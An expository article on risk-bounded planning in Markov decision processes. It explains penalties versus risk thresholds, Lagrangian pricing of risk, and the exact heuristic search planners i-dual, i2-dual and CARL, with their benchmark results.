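# Risk-bounded planning with heuristic search and reinforcement learning

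## Planning under an explicit risk threshold

Risk-bounded planning is a branch of automated planning, the part of artificial intelligence that works out sequences of actions in advance. It deals with agents whose actions have uncertain outcomes, such as a wheeled robot that may slip, an underwater vehicle that may drift onto a rock, or a controller for a chemical tank whose inflow varies. The planner must maximize reward while keeping the probability of failure, or an expected cost, under a numerical limit set by the designer.

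The mathematics comes from operations research. Markov decision processes, the standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty, date from the 1950s. In 1959 Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance-constrained programming, which optimises a quantity subject to requirements that need only hold with a given probability. An early combination of the two is L. A. Rossman's 1977 paper on randomised rules for releasing water from reservoirs, cited by Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*. More recent work applies the idea to robots and other autonomous agents, often with search methods taken from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero.

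### The model and three ways to plan in it

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward for each step and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Many designers add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, so later rewards count for less.

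A robot that collects mineral samples has enough battery for one trip. From its starting junction, it can cross an icy ledge to a sample worth 12.5 or flat ground to a sample worth 4. On the ledge, it slips with probability 0.2 into a pit from which it can't be recovered. The pit is a terminal failure state because the mission ends there. Researchers use larger versions of this setup. In *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026), the robot moves over a map of free cells with four possible motions. A commanded move succeeds with probability 1 − ε and slips to each of the two sideways cells with probability ε/2, so a step with a hazard on one side has a crash probability of ε/2.

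A policy is a rule for choosing the next action in each situation. It is deterministic if it names a single action for each situation, and randomised if it gives probabilities over actions. The risk of a policy is the probability that it ever reaches a failure state. Policy A, the ledge route, earns 12.5 × 0.8 = 10 on average, at a risk of 0.2. Policy B, the flat route, earns 4 at a risk of 0.

Without a limit on risk, the best policy follows from a recursive equation. The value V(s) of a state is the maximum, over all actions, of the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Dynamic programming applies this equation to every state repeatedly until the values converge. This works for small models, but the number of states can quickly become too large. In a maze where the robot can collect each piece of gold once, every extra piece doubles the number of states.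 Brázdil and colleagues used one five-by-five maze with 6,553,600 states.

Heuristic search avoids visiting every state. It starts from the initial state and expands only those states that a good policy might reach, guided by an estimate of the remaining cost or reward. A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the least remaining cost. With an admissible heuristic, the planner can discard a branch as soon as its estimated total cost exceeds that of a plan already found, without losing the optimal plan.

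Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) replaces exhaustive expansion with repeated simulation. Each round follows a tree of possible futures down to a leaf, adds a new node, estimates the return from that node by simulating further with a simple policy or by using a learned function, and passes the result back up to the root. The rule for choosing actions on the way down, usually a variant of UCT, favours actions with a high average return so far and actions that the search has rarely tried. MCTS can run on a simulator alone, without explicit transition probabilities.

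A reinforcement learning agent starts without a table or a search tree. It acts in the world or in a simulator and adjusts its estimates based on what happens. Q-learning, the textbook method, keeps an estimate for each state and action and moves it slightly towards the observed reward plus the highest estimate in the next state. Reinforcement learning also combines well with search. AlphaZero and its descendants use learned estimates at the leaves of a search tree.

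### Penalties and thresholds

A planner that maximises expected reward sends the robot over the ledge, because 10 is more than 4. The designer may not have meant to accept losing one robot in five, but under the reward function the only loss from a fall is the sample that the robot would have brought back.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, study a robot on a six-by-six grid with error cells along two edges and two goals, one of them right beside the error cells. Each move has a 0.21 chance of going in one of the three wrong directions. The risk from every starting cell should be at most 0.13. The reward-maximising policy had an average value of 0.46, about 4% higher than the 0.442 of the policy with the least risk, but it exceeded the risk limit from two cells.

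The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty M from the reward whenever the robot falls. Policy A is then worth 10 − 0.2M and B is still worth 4, so the planner chooses the ledge, with a risk of 0.2, when M is below 30 and the flat ground, with a risk of 0, when M is above 30. If the far sample turns out to be worth 15, A earns 12 before the penalty and the switching point moves to 40, so a penalty of 31 no longer keeps the robot off the ledge. Changing the value of a sample can therefore change how much risk the planner accepts, even when the penalty stays the same.

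Reversing the calculation gives the risk tolerance that a given penalty implies. With M = 100 and the original sample, crossing is worthwhile whenever the probability of a fall is below 8.5/112.5, or about 7.6%. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends finding such indifference points for a reward function and comparing the implied risk tolerance with one that people would accept. The paper reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and proposes eight checks for reward functions, the third of which is for undesired risk tolerance. On each of the first three checks, most or all of the reward functions tested failed.

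So a penalty does encode a tolerance for risk, but the designer has to work out what it is. Geibel and Wysotzki make the same complaint about large negative rewards, because the policy will tend to avoid error states but the remaining risk is unknown. They also object on moral grounds. In a chemical plant the return represents the yield, and it seems wrong to them to include an explosion that may kill people in the same measure.

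In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for using constraints instead of penalties in deep learning. A penalty coefficient sets how much of one quantity to trade for another, while a constraint sets the level that one of them must meet. Reaching a chosen level with a coefficient requires guessing a value, training, measuring the result and guessing again. In an example about shrinking a neural network to half its parameters, this took seven full runs. They also argue that constraints improve accountability, which applies well to safety. Lowering a coefficient looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit from 0.1 to 0.2 is a visible change that somebody can contest.

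Risk thresholds also have drawbacks. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a penalty may suit a soft preference better, that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a constraint satisfied on training data may be violated on new data. A fixed limit can also be unsuitable when rewards vary. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, imagine a submarine exploring the oceans of Europa. A low limit keeps it away from every obstacle, including those beside the best samples, while a high limit lets it scrape along rocks for a trivial gain. They therefore let the permitted risk grow with the expected reward. This seems reasonable for scientific missions but is harder to defend where the people bearing the risk do not share in the reward. Most of the literature keeps the limit constant.

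### Two kinds of limit

An expected-cost constraint attaches a cost c to every step, alongside the reward, and requires that the accumulated cost be at most Δ on average:

E[ c₀ + γ_c·c₁ + γ_c²·c₂ + … ] ≤ Δ

Here γ_c is a discount factor for costs, which may differ from the one for rewards. An MDP with one or more such requirements is a constrained MDP (CMDP). Cost can mean fuel, delay, wear or fines. For instance, *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) assigns a cost of 0.1 to each accepted order a vehicle delivers late in a model of Manhattan.

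A chance constraint limits a probability instead:

P( the agent ever enters a failure state ) ≤ Δ

*ConstrainedZero* (2024) recommends this form as intuitive for users, because Δ is the target failure probability and aviation and finance often state their requirements that way. A policy is feasible if it meets its constraint in either form.

A limit on expected cost is equivalent to a limit on risk, the probability of failure, when entering a failure state costs 1 and ends the run, all other steps cost 0, and costs are not discounted. Each run then has a total cost of 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, so the expected cost equals the risk. Geibel and Wysotzki prove this result, which allows any algorithm for constrained MDPs to handle a bound on the probability of terminal failure.

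Discounting can make a policy appear to meet a risk threshold that it violates. Suppose a policy fails with probability 0.2, always at step 20. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, its discounted risk is 0.2 × 0.95²⁰, roughly 0.07. The policy therefore passes a threshold of 0.1, although its true risk is twice that limit. Geibel and Wysotzki note that discounted risk can never exceed true risk, so discounting never makes a policy look riskier than it is.

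If the agent can continue after a failure, the error goes the other way. Any run with a failure has at least one, so the expected number of failures per run is at least as large as the probability of one or more failures. The two can differ widely. For example, a policy that hits four traps in 5% of runs and none in the rest has an expected count of 0.2 and a failure probability of 0.05. A limit of 0.1 on the expected count would reject this policy, although it satisfies a chance constraint with the same limit.

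The same inequality, known as Boole's inequality, is a standard tool in control engineering. It states that the probability of at least one of several bad events is at most the sum of their probabilities. A designer with an overall risk limit can therefore divide it into shares, one for each time step or obstacle, and enforce each share separately. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) divides the limit this way. This method keeps the total risk within the limit but is cautious, because the sum counts a run with several violations more than once.

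Counting every violation still has an advantage, because it gives the policy a reason to avoid further violations after the first. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) compares a method based on Boole's inequality with one that uses the exact probability of staying safe throughout. The exact method avoids the extra caution that Boole's inequality introduces. But in a simulated task, its vehicle kept driving through the forbidden zone after entering it, because the run already counted as a failure and only the travel cost was left to minimise. This cannot happen if failure destroys the robot, but if the robot survives, the designer has to decide whether a second violation is as bad as the first and choose the constraint accordingly.

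When execution can continue after a failure, a planner can still treat the probability of at least one failure as an expected cost by adding a flag to the state that records whether a failure has already occurred. The cost is 1 when the flag changes and 0 otherwise. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) similarly enlarges the state. Its constraint depends on the whole trajectory, which rules out ordinary dynamic programming, so the method adds a state variable to restore the Markov property.

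The term "chance constraint" sometimes refers to a broader requirement. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), the accumulated discounted cost must stay within a budget d with probability at least 1 − δ. This requires choosing both the budget and δ, the allowed probability of exceeding it. With a budget of 0 and costs only for failure, the definition reduces to the one above. With a positive budget, the policy may need to depend on the cost accumulated so far, so the framework allows policies that store such information.

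### Mixing policies, and the price of risk

In the robot example with Δ = 0.1, policy A is not allowed because its risk is 0.2. If the robot must follow a deterministic policy, only B remains, and the best expected reward is 4.

If the agent chooses randomly at the junction, taking the ledge with probability p, its expected reward is 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p and its risk is 0.2p. The risk limit of 0.1 allows p up to 0.5, which gives an expected reward of 7, compared with 4 for B. The reward is higher because the random choice uses all of the permitted risk, while B uses none of it.

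An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained MDP may have only randomised ones. According to results by Feinberg and Shwartz, reported by Geibel and Wysotzki, a problem with a fixed starting state, one constraint and equal discount factors has an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state, between only two actions. Exact methods find such policies with a linear program over expected visits to states.

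The number 7 also follows from the Lagrangian, which turns the constraint into a price. For a price λ ≥ 0 per unit of risk, give each policy the score

reward + λ × (Δ − risk)

A policy's score increases by λ times the amount its risk is below the limit, or decreases by λ times the amount it is above. Policy A exceeds the limit by 0.1 and scores 10 − 0.1λ, while policy B is 0.1 below the limit and scores 4 + 0.1λ.

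| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Larger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 30 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 40 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The added term is never negative for a feasible policy, so the policy's score is at least its reward. A mixture's score is a weighted average of A's and B's scores, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The larger of A's and B's scores at any λ is therefore an upper bound on the reward of every feasible policy, including mixtures. The lowest such bound is 7, at λ = 30. The even mixture has a reward of 7, so no feasible policy can do better.

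The value 30 is the slope of the problem's Pareto curve, which plots the best achievable reward against risk. The curve is a straight line from B, at risk 0 and reward 4, to A, at risk 0.2 and reward 10, which gives a slope of 6/0.2. Loosening the risk limit by one percentage point therefore raises the best achievable reward by 0.3. The slope also explains why the planner switched routes at a penalty of 30. At that penalty, A, B and every mixture of them score the same, so the risk constraint, not the penalty, determines the even mixture.

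If the designer forbids randomising, the best feasible policy earns 4 but the ceiling stays at 7, and no choice of λ closes this duality gap of 3. Maximising the score can also miss good deterministic policies. Suppose there is also a policy C that earns 6 at a risk of exactly 0.1. C is the best deterministic choice, but the planner will never select it, because C scores 6 at every λ while at least one of A and B scores 7 or more.

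Ramirez and colleagues also prove that no penalty coefficient gives the correct answer in a textbook case outside planning, which is to minimise cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some ε. Every coefficient leads to one end of the interval or the other, but the correct answer lies in between. In general, a fixed weighting reaches only the points of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, roughly the outline of a string stretched around the curve. Randomising fills in the parts of the curve that dip inside this outline, which is why the Lagrangian works for randomised policies but leaves a gap for deterministic ones.

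Many designers still want deterministic policies, even though finding the best one is computationally hard. Ayton and Williams cite the argument that randomised policies are difficult to execute reliably, especially when several agents must act together, and add that deterministic plans are easier to interpret and repeat. Geibel and Wysotzki restrict themselves to deterministic policies partly for predictability. Brázdil and colleagues favour randomised policies, arguing that they are strictly more powerful. In the robot example, randomising gains 3 units of reward. However, under the even mixture, half of all missions run at a risk of 0.2, and the policy meets the limit of 0.1 only when risk is averaged over both outcomes of the coin toss.

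### The risk budget

This raises the question of what limit applies once a mission is under way. Brázdil and colleagues give a small example. The threshold is Δ = 0.6, and the agent takes an action that leads to failure with probability 0.5. Suppose it survives, and let r be its risk from then on. The total risk, as seen from the start, is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × r

The total risk, 0.5 + 0.5r, is at most 0.6 only if r is at most 0.2. The surviving agent's risk budget therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.2. If it kept planning with 0.6, the total risk could reach 0.8. Simply subtracting 0.5 from 0.6 would give a budget of 0.1, which is stricter than necessary because the agent takes the further risk only in the half of cases in which it survives. In general, the planner subtracts the risk assigned to all the other outcomes from the threshold and divides the result by the probability of the outcome that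 occurred.

Choices made by coin toss need the same accounting. Suppose the robot tosses its coin, gets the flat route, and then replans with Δ = 0.1 before setting off. The best plan is again an even mixture, so it tosses again. If it repeats this each time it gets the flat route, then after three tosses it has chosen the ledge with probability 0.875, for a risk of 0.175. With further tosses the risk approaches 0.2, even though each plan was feasible when the robot made it. The correct budget after the first toss is 0.2 if the coin chose the ledge and 0 if it chose the flat route, which averages to the original 0.1. Kurečka and colleagues give the example of an even bet that costs C when lost, which adds C/2 to the policy's expected cost whether or not the agent wins.

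A risk budget complicates planning because all branches of the plan share it. Taking less risk in one possible future allows the agent to take more in another, so the best action in a state depends on both the state and how much of the budget the plan has assigned to it. The simple recursion for V(s) does not include this amount.

Expected-cost limits can also produce behaviour that looks wrong partway through execution. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes a rover with an expected-cost limit of 5 that finds its tunnel full of rocks. The optimal policy still goes through, at an expected cost of 8, because rocks were unlikely at the outset and the average over all futures is still under 5. The paper calls this pathological and proposes that the limit also hold at later steps. One can defend the policy, since the designer only asked for a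 limit on the average at the start. But a designer who wants to avoid excessive risk on every branch has to specify that separately, which will usually reduce the reward.

### Kinds of guarantee

Algorithms for these problems differ a good deal in what their authors can prove, and the word "safe" covers all of the following.

- Optimal and feasible. The policy meets the limit, and no other policy of the permitted kind earns more. The permitted kind matters. Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO\**, present a search that returns optimal policies among deterministic ones with a finite horizon, and a randomised policy might still earn more.
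- Feasible but cautious. The method enforces a condition that is stricter than the limit and easier to check. Vulcan, the algorithm of Ayton and Williams, tests each possible history separately, so every policy it accepts is within the limit, but it may reject the true optimum. On problems small enough to solve exactly, they report an average loss of a few percent.
- Feasible in the limit of unlimited search. Kurečka and colleagues prove that, if a feasible policy exists, then for any margin ε there is some number of simulations per decision at which their planner's expected cost is at most Δ + ε. The theorem does not supply the number, so it gives no assurance about a robot with 50 milliseconds to decide.
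- Statistical. Somebody runs the finished policy many times and draws a conclusion with a stated confidence. If 300 independent runs contain no failure, for example, one can say with 95% confidence that the risk is below about 1%. No proof about the algorithm is needed, but the runs must resemble the situations in which the agent will later work.
- None. Brázdil and colleagues state openly that their planner loses its formal guarantees because it relies on a predictor, a learned function that estimates future reward and risk. They accept this in exchange for scale, and support the method with experiments.

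The guarantees on this list differ in what the designer knows before deployment, so a lower one does not imply a more dangerous policy. A planner with a theorem may exceed its risk threshold when time runs short, and one without any proof may stay well within its threshold in every test.

Even the strongest of these guarantees applies only to the model. If the ice on the ledge is worse than the designer measured and the robot slips with probability 0.3, the even mixture has a risk of 0.15 rather than the 0.1 proved from the designer's measurement. The guarantees also cover only the failure states the designer listed. If the designer listed only the pit, a robot that parks across an emergency exit has a calculated risk of 0.

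## Exact heuristic search: i-dual and CARL

If the designer has a complete model, a linear program can find the best randomised policy within a limit on expected cost. The program must cover every state the agent could reach, so it becomes impractical for large models. Two heuristic search planners, i-dual and CARL, find the same optimum while examining only part of the model. I-dual comes from Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues' *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2016), and CARL from Schmalz and Trevizan's *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025).

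Both planners solve constrained stochastic shortest path problems (CSSPs), in which an agent must reach a goal at the least expected primary cost, such as time, while keeping the expected totals of its secondary costs, such as fuel, within limits. The sample-collecting robot fits this form if the primary cost is the value it fails to bring back, out of a possible 12.5, and the secondary cost is 1 for falling into the pit. The ledge then has an expected cost of 0.2 × 12.5 = 2.5 and a risk of 0.2, while the flat route has an expected cost of 8.5 and no risk. Under a risk limit of 0.1, the even mixture of the two is still the best policy, with an expected cost of 5.5.

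### A linear program over expected visits

The program has one variable x(s,a), called an occupation measure, for each state s and action a. It is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s before the run ends, so it can exceed 1. For example, if each push has a 50% chance of opening a sticky hatch, a robot that pushes until the hatch opens will push twice on average.

Expected visits behave like a fluid in a network of pipes. One unit enters at the starting state, splits according to the agent's choices and the transition probabilities, and drains out at the goals. Write out(s) for the sum of x(s,a) over all actions in s, and in(s) for the flow that arrives in s, which is the sum of x(s′,a′) × P(s | s′,a′) over all states and actions that can lead there. The program minimises the expected primary cost, Σ x(s,a)·C₀(a), under these conditions:

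- No flow is negative.
- At the starting state, out(s) − in(s) = 1.
- At every other state except the goals, out(s) = in(s).
- The flow into all the goals adds up to 1.
- For each secondary cost i with limit uᵢ, Σ x(s,a)·Cᵢ(a) ≤ uᵢ.

For the robot, the program has two variables. It minimises 2.5·x(ledge) + 8.5·x(flat), subject to x(ledge) + x(flat) = 1 and 0.2·x(ledge) ≤ 0.1. The solution sets both variables to 0.5.

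The policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s,a)/out(s), which is the flow for that action divided by the total flow out of the state. This is undefined where out(s) is zero. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which uses the same program with discounting, allows any action in such states because the agent never reaches them in the model. If the model omits a way of reaching one of these states, a real robot could end up there with no useful instruction to follow.

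Trevizan and colleagues explain why they optimise expected visits rather than the values used in dynamic programming. With values, each cost needs its own value function, and all of these functions must describe the same randomised policy. The unknown action probabilities then multiply the unknown values, so the problem is no longer linear or even convex. With expected visits, one set of flow equations serves any number of costs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about budgets in general, noting that each one adds a single linear inequality whose multiplier is the constraint's shadow price. Because the inequality sums over all branches of the plan, solving the program also divides the risk budget among them.

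Solving the program takes time polynomial in the number of states, whereas finding the best deterministic policy is NP-complete. The program can still be very large, because it has one variable for each state-action pair. The maze with 6,553,600 states would need about 26 million variables if each state had four actions. Most of these would be unnecessary, because a good policy often visits only a small fraction of the states the agent could reach.

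### How i-dual grows the program

i-dual starts with a tiny version of the linear program and enlarges it where the solution leads.

1. The partial problem contains only the starting state.
2. The planner expands the boundary states that the current solution reaches, which in the first round means the starting state. It adds all their actions and every state to which those actions can lead.
3. Each unexpanded state becomes a temporary goal. Flow that arrives there pays an estimate of the remaining primary cost and of each remaining secondary cost.
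4. The planner solves the linear program for this partial problem, counting the estimates in the objective and against the limits.
5. If any flow still reaches an unexpanded state, the planner returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops and reads off the policy.

The proof of optimality depends on admissible heuristics, meaning that no estimate exceeds the true least cost from its state. If a policy that is feasible in the full problem is cut off at the boundary, its costs in the partial problem are no higher than its real costs, so it still meets the limits. The best solution of the partial problem therefore costs no more than the true optimum. When the flow no longer reaches the boundary, that solution contains no estimates, so its costs are real. It is then feasible in the full problem and, because it costs no more than the optimum, it is optimal. The argument covers both randomised and deterministic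 policies.

Suppose the robot's junction has a third exit, into a cave with a million states, and the heuristics give lower bounds of 9 on its cost and 0.05 on its risk. The flat route has a lower cost and a lower risk than these bounds, so the linear program never sends flow into the cave and the planner never explores it.

To get an admissible estimate for one cost, a planner can drop all the limits and the other costs, then find the least expected cost of the ordinary problem that remains. Computing this exactly would take too long, so planners usually relax the problem further by letting the agent choose the outcome of each action. The problem is then deterministic, and standard heuristics such as h-max and LM-cut apply. The resulting estimates are admissible but often weak. For example, a robot that can choose its outcomes never slips, so the estimated risk at the junction is zero.

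Even with inadmissible heuristics, i-dual's final policy always satisfies the cost limits, because the linear program enforces the limits on real costs by the time the search stops. If only the primary cost is overestimated, i-dual still finds a feasible policy whenever one exists, but that policy may not be optimal. Overestimating a secondary cost is worse, because i-dual may discard every feasible policy and wrongly report that none exists.

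Trevizan and colleagues compared i-dual with the full linear program, allowing 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per run. In their search-and-rescue problems, a vehicle must find a survivor on a grid and bring them to safety as fast as possible, with a limit on expected fuel use. One survivor's location is known, and others may be in uncertain cells. On five-by-five grids where at least half the cells were uncertain, the full program solved none of 240 instances, while i-dual with admissible heuristics solved 202.

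The gap was also large in Exploding Blocks World, where an agent rearranges blocks that can blow up whatever lies beneath them. The limit applies to the expected number of destroyed blocks. On a five-block problem with a limit of 0.10, the full program took 849 seconds and covered 342,650 states. i-dual took under 10 seconds and covered 3,466. It also solved problems with up to eight blocks, while the full program solved none with more than five.

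The result was reversed on the elevator problems, where the planner routes elevators with as few movements as possible, subject to limits on each passenger's expected waiting and travel time. With two elevators, two passengers waiting and one still to arrive, the full program solved all 30 instances and the best admissible version of i-dual solved 16. Computing LM-cut took about 40% of the running time on these problems, and h-max gave too little guidance. With a single elevator, there were fewer than 40,000 reachable states, so it was sensible to write out the whole program. With an inadmissible heuristic, i-dual solved some three-elevator problems on which the full program and every admissible version failed, but its solutions were no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

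### Better heuristics and i2-dual

The elevator results suggested that the heuristic estimates were the weak point. *Occupation Measure Heuristics for Probabilistic Planning* (Trevizan, Thiébaux and Haslum, 2017) introduced admissible heuristics that retain the probabilities of action outcomes.

A state usually consists of several variables, such as the robot's position, its load and the condition of its wheels. The heuristic h-pom builds a separate small flow program for each variable and constrains these programs to give the same expected number of times the agent takes each action. Every real policy satisfies these constraints, so the minimum cost under them is a lower bound on the true cost. In the robot example's program for position, a fifth of the ledge flow still goes into the pit.

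A simpler heuristic, h-roc, counts only how often each outcome of each action occurs, and requires those counts to match the action's outcome probabilities. For the ledge, that means four crossings for every fall. In principle h-roc can be weaker than h-pom, but on the problems tested the two gave the same estimates, and planners with h-roc ran up to 46 times faster.

Both heuristics are linear programs, so adding the cost limits to them is easy. The resulting heuristics, c-pom and c-roc, capture interactions between costs. For example, a fuel estimate that ignores a limit on travel time is based on the most economical driving, even when the limit rules it out. Including the time limit raises the estimate to a more realistic level.

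These heuristics are still inaccurate because they allow each boundary state the whole limit, even if the agent has already used most of it on the way there. The planner cannot calculate the remaining amount beforehand because it depends on the policy, which is still being optimized. i2-dual, the planner in the same 2017 paper, solves this by putting the heuristic's equations and the policy's equations into one linear program, so the solver adjusts the policy and the estimates together. Flow that reaches the boundary continues into the small programs for the individual variables, and a single inequality limits the cost so far plus the estimated remainder.

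This helped most where the limits were tight. The test problems included a modular printer whose unreliable components each jam with probability 0.1, with a limit on the expected number of jams. i2-dual solved between 30% and 100% of the runs on 13 printer problems that no other planner could solve, and it was up to 34 times as fast as the next best planner. The gains in search and rescue were smaller. On the hardest five-by-five grids, i2-dual solved 6 of 30 instances, against 2 for i-dual with LM-cut and h-max.

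### How CARL searches over prices

i-dual and i2-dual use heuristics to decide which states to add, but the linear program itself still treats every state in the partial problem alike. For problems without constraints there are much faster methods, which update state values and use heuristics throughout. CARL turns the constrained problem into a short series of unconstrained ones in order to use them.

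CARL does this with the Lagrangian, which weights each secondary cost Cᵢ by a nonnegative multiplier λᵢ and adds it to the primary cost C₀. For fixed multipliers, each action costs C₀ + λ₁C₁ + … + λₙCₙ, and the planner subtracts the constant λ₁u₁ + … + λₙuₙ from the total. The result is an ordinary shortest path problem with a deterministic optimal policy. Because the problem uses costs instead of rewards, its optimal value L(λ) is a lower bound on the cost of every feasible policy, and CARL looks for the multipliers that maximize this bound.

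The best policy for the current Lagrange multipliers shows which way to adjust them. If the policy exceeds a limit, that limit's multiplier is too low, and if it stays below the limit, the multiplier may be too high. As long as π remains the best policy, the excess, Cᵢ(π) − uᵢ, is the slope of L as that multiplier changes. Where two policies tie, L has a kink and no single slope, so mathematicians use a subgradient instead.

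For the robot, CARL starts with the multiplier λ at 0. The ledge is best, with a cost of 2.5, but it exceeds the risk limit by 0.1, so its cost as a function of λ is 2.5 + 0.1λ. At λ = 40 the flat route is best, with a cost of 8.5 − 0.1λ. The two lines cross at λ = 30, where both costs are 5.5. CARL would solve the problem again at λ = 30, find that no policy has a cost below 5.5, and stop. With several limits, it uses coordinate search, repeating this line search for one multiplier at a time while holding the others fixed.

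CARL may have to solve many unconstrained problems, so it must solve each one quickly. It uses CG-iLAO*, an algorithm from *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2024). When its predecessor, iLAO*, expands a state, it adds all of that state's actions and then recomputes the expected cost of each one at every update. CG-iLAO* adds only the actions that currently look best. An omitted action may become attractive later if the value of its state rises or the value of a state it leads to falls. CG-iLAO* keeps a list of these cases and checks only them. In tests it considered 43% to 65% of the actions that iLAO* did, and with the h-roc heuristic it solved all 1,300 instances in the time allowed, against 1,200 for iLAO*.

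The same list lets CARL reuse old solutions. When CARL changes the Lagrange multipliers, the values from the last problem are usually a good starting point for the next. Some may now be too high, though, and most heuristic searches would then lose their guarantee of optimality. CG-iLAO* adds the affected states to its list and corrects their values. CARL also stores each expected cost separately for every state, so it can read off the excess without evaluating the policy again.

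The heuristic must also be adjusted so that its estimate is admissible for the combined cost. Schmalz and Trevizan run a standard heuristic on the current combined cost, record which actions it used, and add up each cost separately over those actions. This estimate is accurate but must be recomputed whenever the weights on the costs change. Using a separate admissible estimate for each cost is less accurate, but those estimates stay valid for any weights.

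### From tied policies to a randomised one

At the best Lagrange multipliers λ, several deterministic policies tie, as the ledge and the flat route do at 30. Any optimal randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic ones. Its value at these multipliers is L(λ), the lowest any policy can have, so every policy in the mixture must have that value too. CARL therefore needs only the tied policies to build an optimal randomised policy.

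Ordinary heuristic search doesn't find all the tied policies, because it stops once it has one policy with accurate values and may leave the values of other, equally good policies wrong. CARL continues until the values are accurate in every state that any of the tied policies can reach. It then solves a small system of flow equations over expected visits, using only the tied actions. In this system, the primary cost must equal L(λ), a secondary cost with a positive multiplier must equal its limit, and one with a multiplier of zero must not exceed its limit. For the robot, the only solution is the even mixture.

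An earlier algorithm by Hong and Williams searches for Lagrange multipliers in much the same way as CARL, but it looks for deterministic policies, which may leave a duality gap. It therefore needs a slow second stage to enumerate candidate policies. CARL avoids that stage by allowing randomised policies, and it finds the multipliers about twice as fast on average.

*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses a related argument to prove that there is no duality gap when the probability of failure is limited over an unlimited horizon. The proof mixes near-optimal policies for two different limits to show that the best achievable cost is a convex function of the limit, which implies that there is no gap. This justifies using Lagrange multipliers for risk beyond CARL's finite models, but the paper does not provide a comparable search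 algorithm. As of October 2026, CARL still appears to be the most recent exact heuristic search planner for CSSPs.

### CARL's benchmark results

Schmalz and Trevizan tested CARL on 43 problems with 30 instances each, again with 30 minutes and 4 GB per run. CARL solved 1,264 of the 1,290 instances, while the earlier methods solved 808. All 26 failures were in the elevator problems. The table shows some of the harder cases. For each, it lists the number of instances solved out of 30 and the mean time over the solved ones. CARL uses its version of h-roc throughout, and i-dual uses the better of two heuristics.

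| Problem | CARL | i-dual | i2-dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue, 5×5 grid, 75% of cells uncertain, survivor at distance 4 | 30 (127 s) | 6 (499 s) | 8 (349 s) |
| Exploding blocks, 8 blocks, limit 0.3 | 30 (300 s) | 0 | 0 |
| One elevator, 2 passengers waiting, 1 to arrive | 25 (14 s) | 30 (10 s) | 30 (174 s) |
| Two elevators, 1 passenger waiting, 2 to arrive | 20 (1,322 s) | 1 (1,799 s) | 0 |
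| Printer, at most 0.2 failed components, limited use of one component | 30 (601 s) | 0 | 30 (65 s) |
| Printer, at most 0.6 failed components, limited use of one component | 30 (318 s) | 0 | 0 |

The paper also reports that CARL was on average ten times as fast as the strongest earlier planner and 42 times as fast as i2-dual. Both figures come from the problems with full coverage in three of the five domains: search and rescue, exploding blocks, and a driving problem called Triangle Tireworld. They exclude the elevators and printer domains, where the earlier planners sometimes do better.

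CARL's heuristics ignore the limits, and on the four printer problems with the tightest limits, i2-dual is roughly three to nine times as fast as CARL. With the c-roc heuristic, which includes the limits, CARL's mean time on one of the tightest printer problems fell from 311 seconds to 1.5. But c-roc's estimates can be too high for CARL, because c-roc estimates the cost of policies that obey the limits, while CARL's unconstrained problems also allow lower-cost policies that break them. CARL found the optimum whenever it finished with c-roc, though this isn't guaranteed.

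CARL is fast partly because it rarely has to try many prices. It solved 6.7 unconstrained problems per instance on average and never more than 30. On average, only 0.62 of the final prices were above zero. In Triangle Tireworld, where a car may get a flat tyre on any road and the driver has limited amounts of money for spares, all the prices were zero in almost every problem. A price of zero means that the limit does not raise the optimal cost. Such problems test whether a planner can quickly establish that a limit is harmless, but they are weak evidence of how it performs when cost and risk conflict. The paper fairly notes that the benchmarks came from earlier work and were not chosen to suit CARL, but tests on more problems with several positive prices would be useful.

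The instances are also still small by robotics standards. Their difficulty comes more from uncertainty than from physical size. A grid of 25 cells is hard because the planner must account for every combination of cells that might contain survivors.

### What the guarantee requires

CARL is proven optimal in the limit as two numerical tolerances go to zero. One of them, η, controls the search for the Lagrange multipliers λ. The resulting error is easy to bound because the optimal cost lies between L(λ) at the final multipliers and the cost of the policy found. If this gap is too large, the user can reduce η and run the search again.

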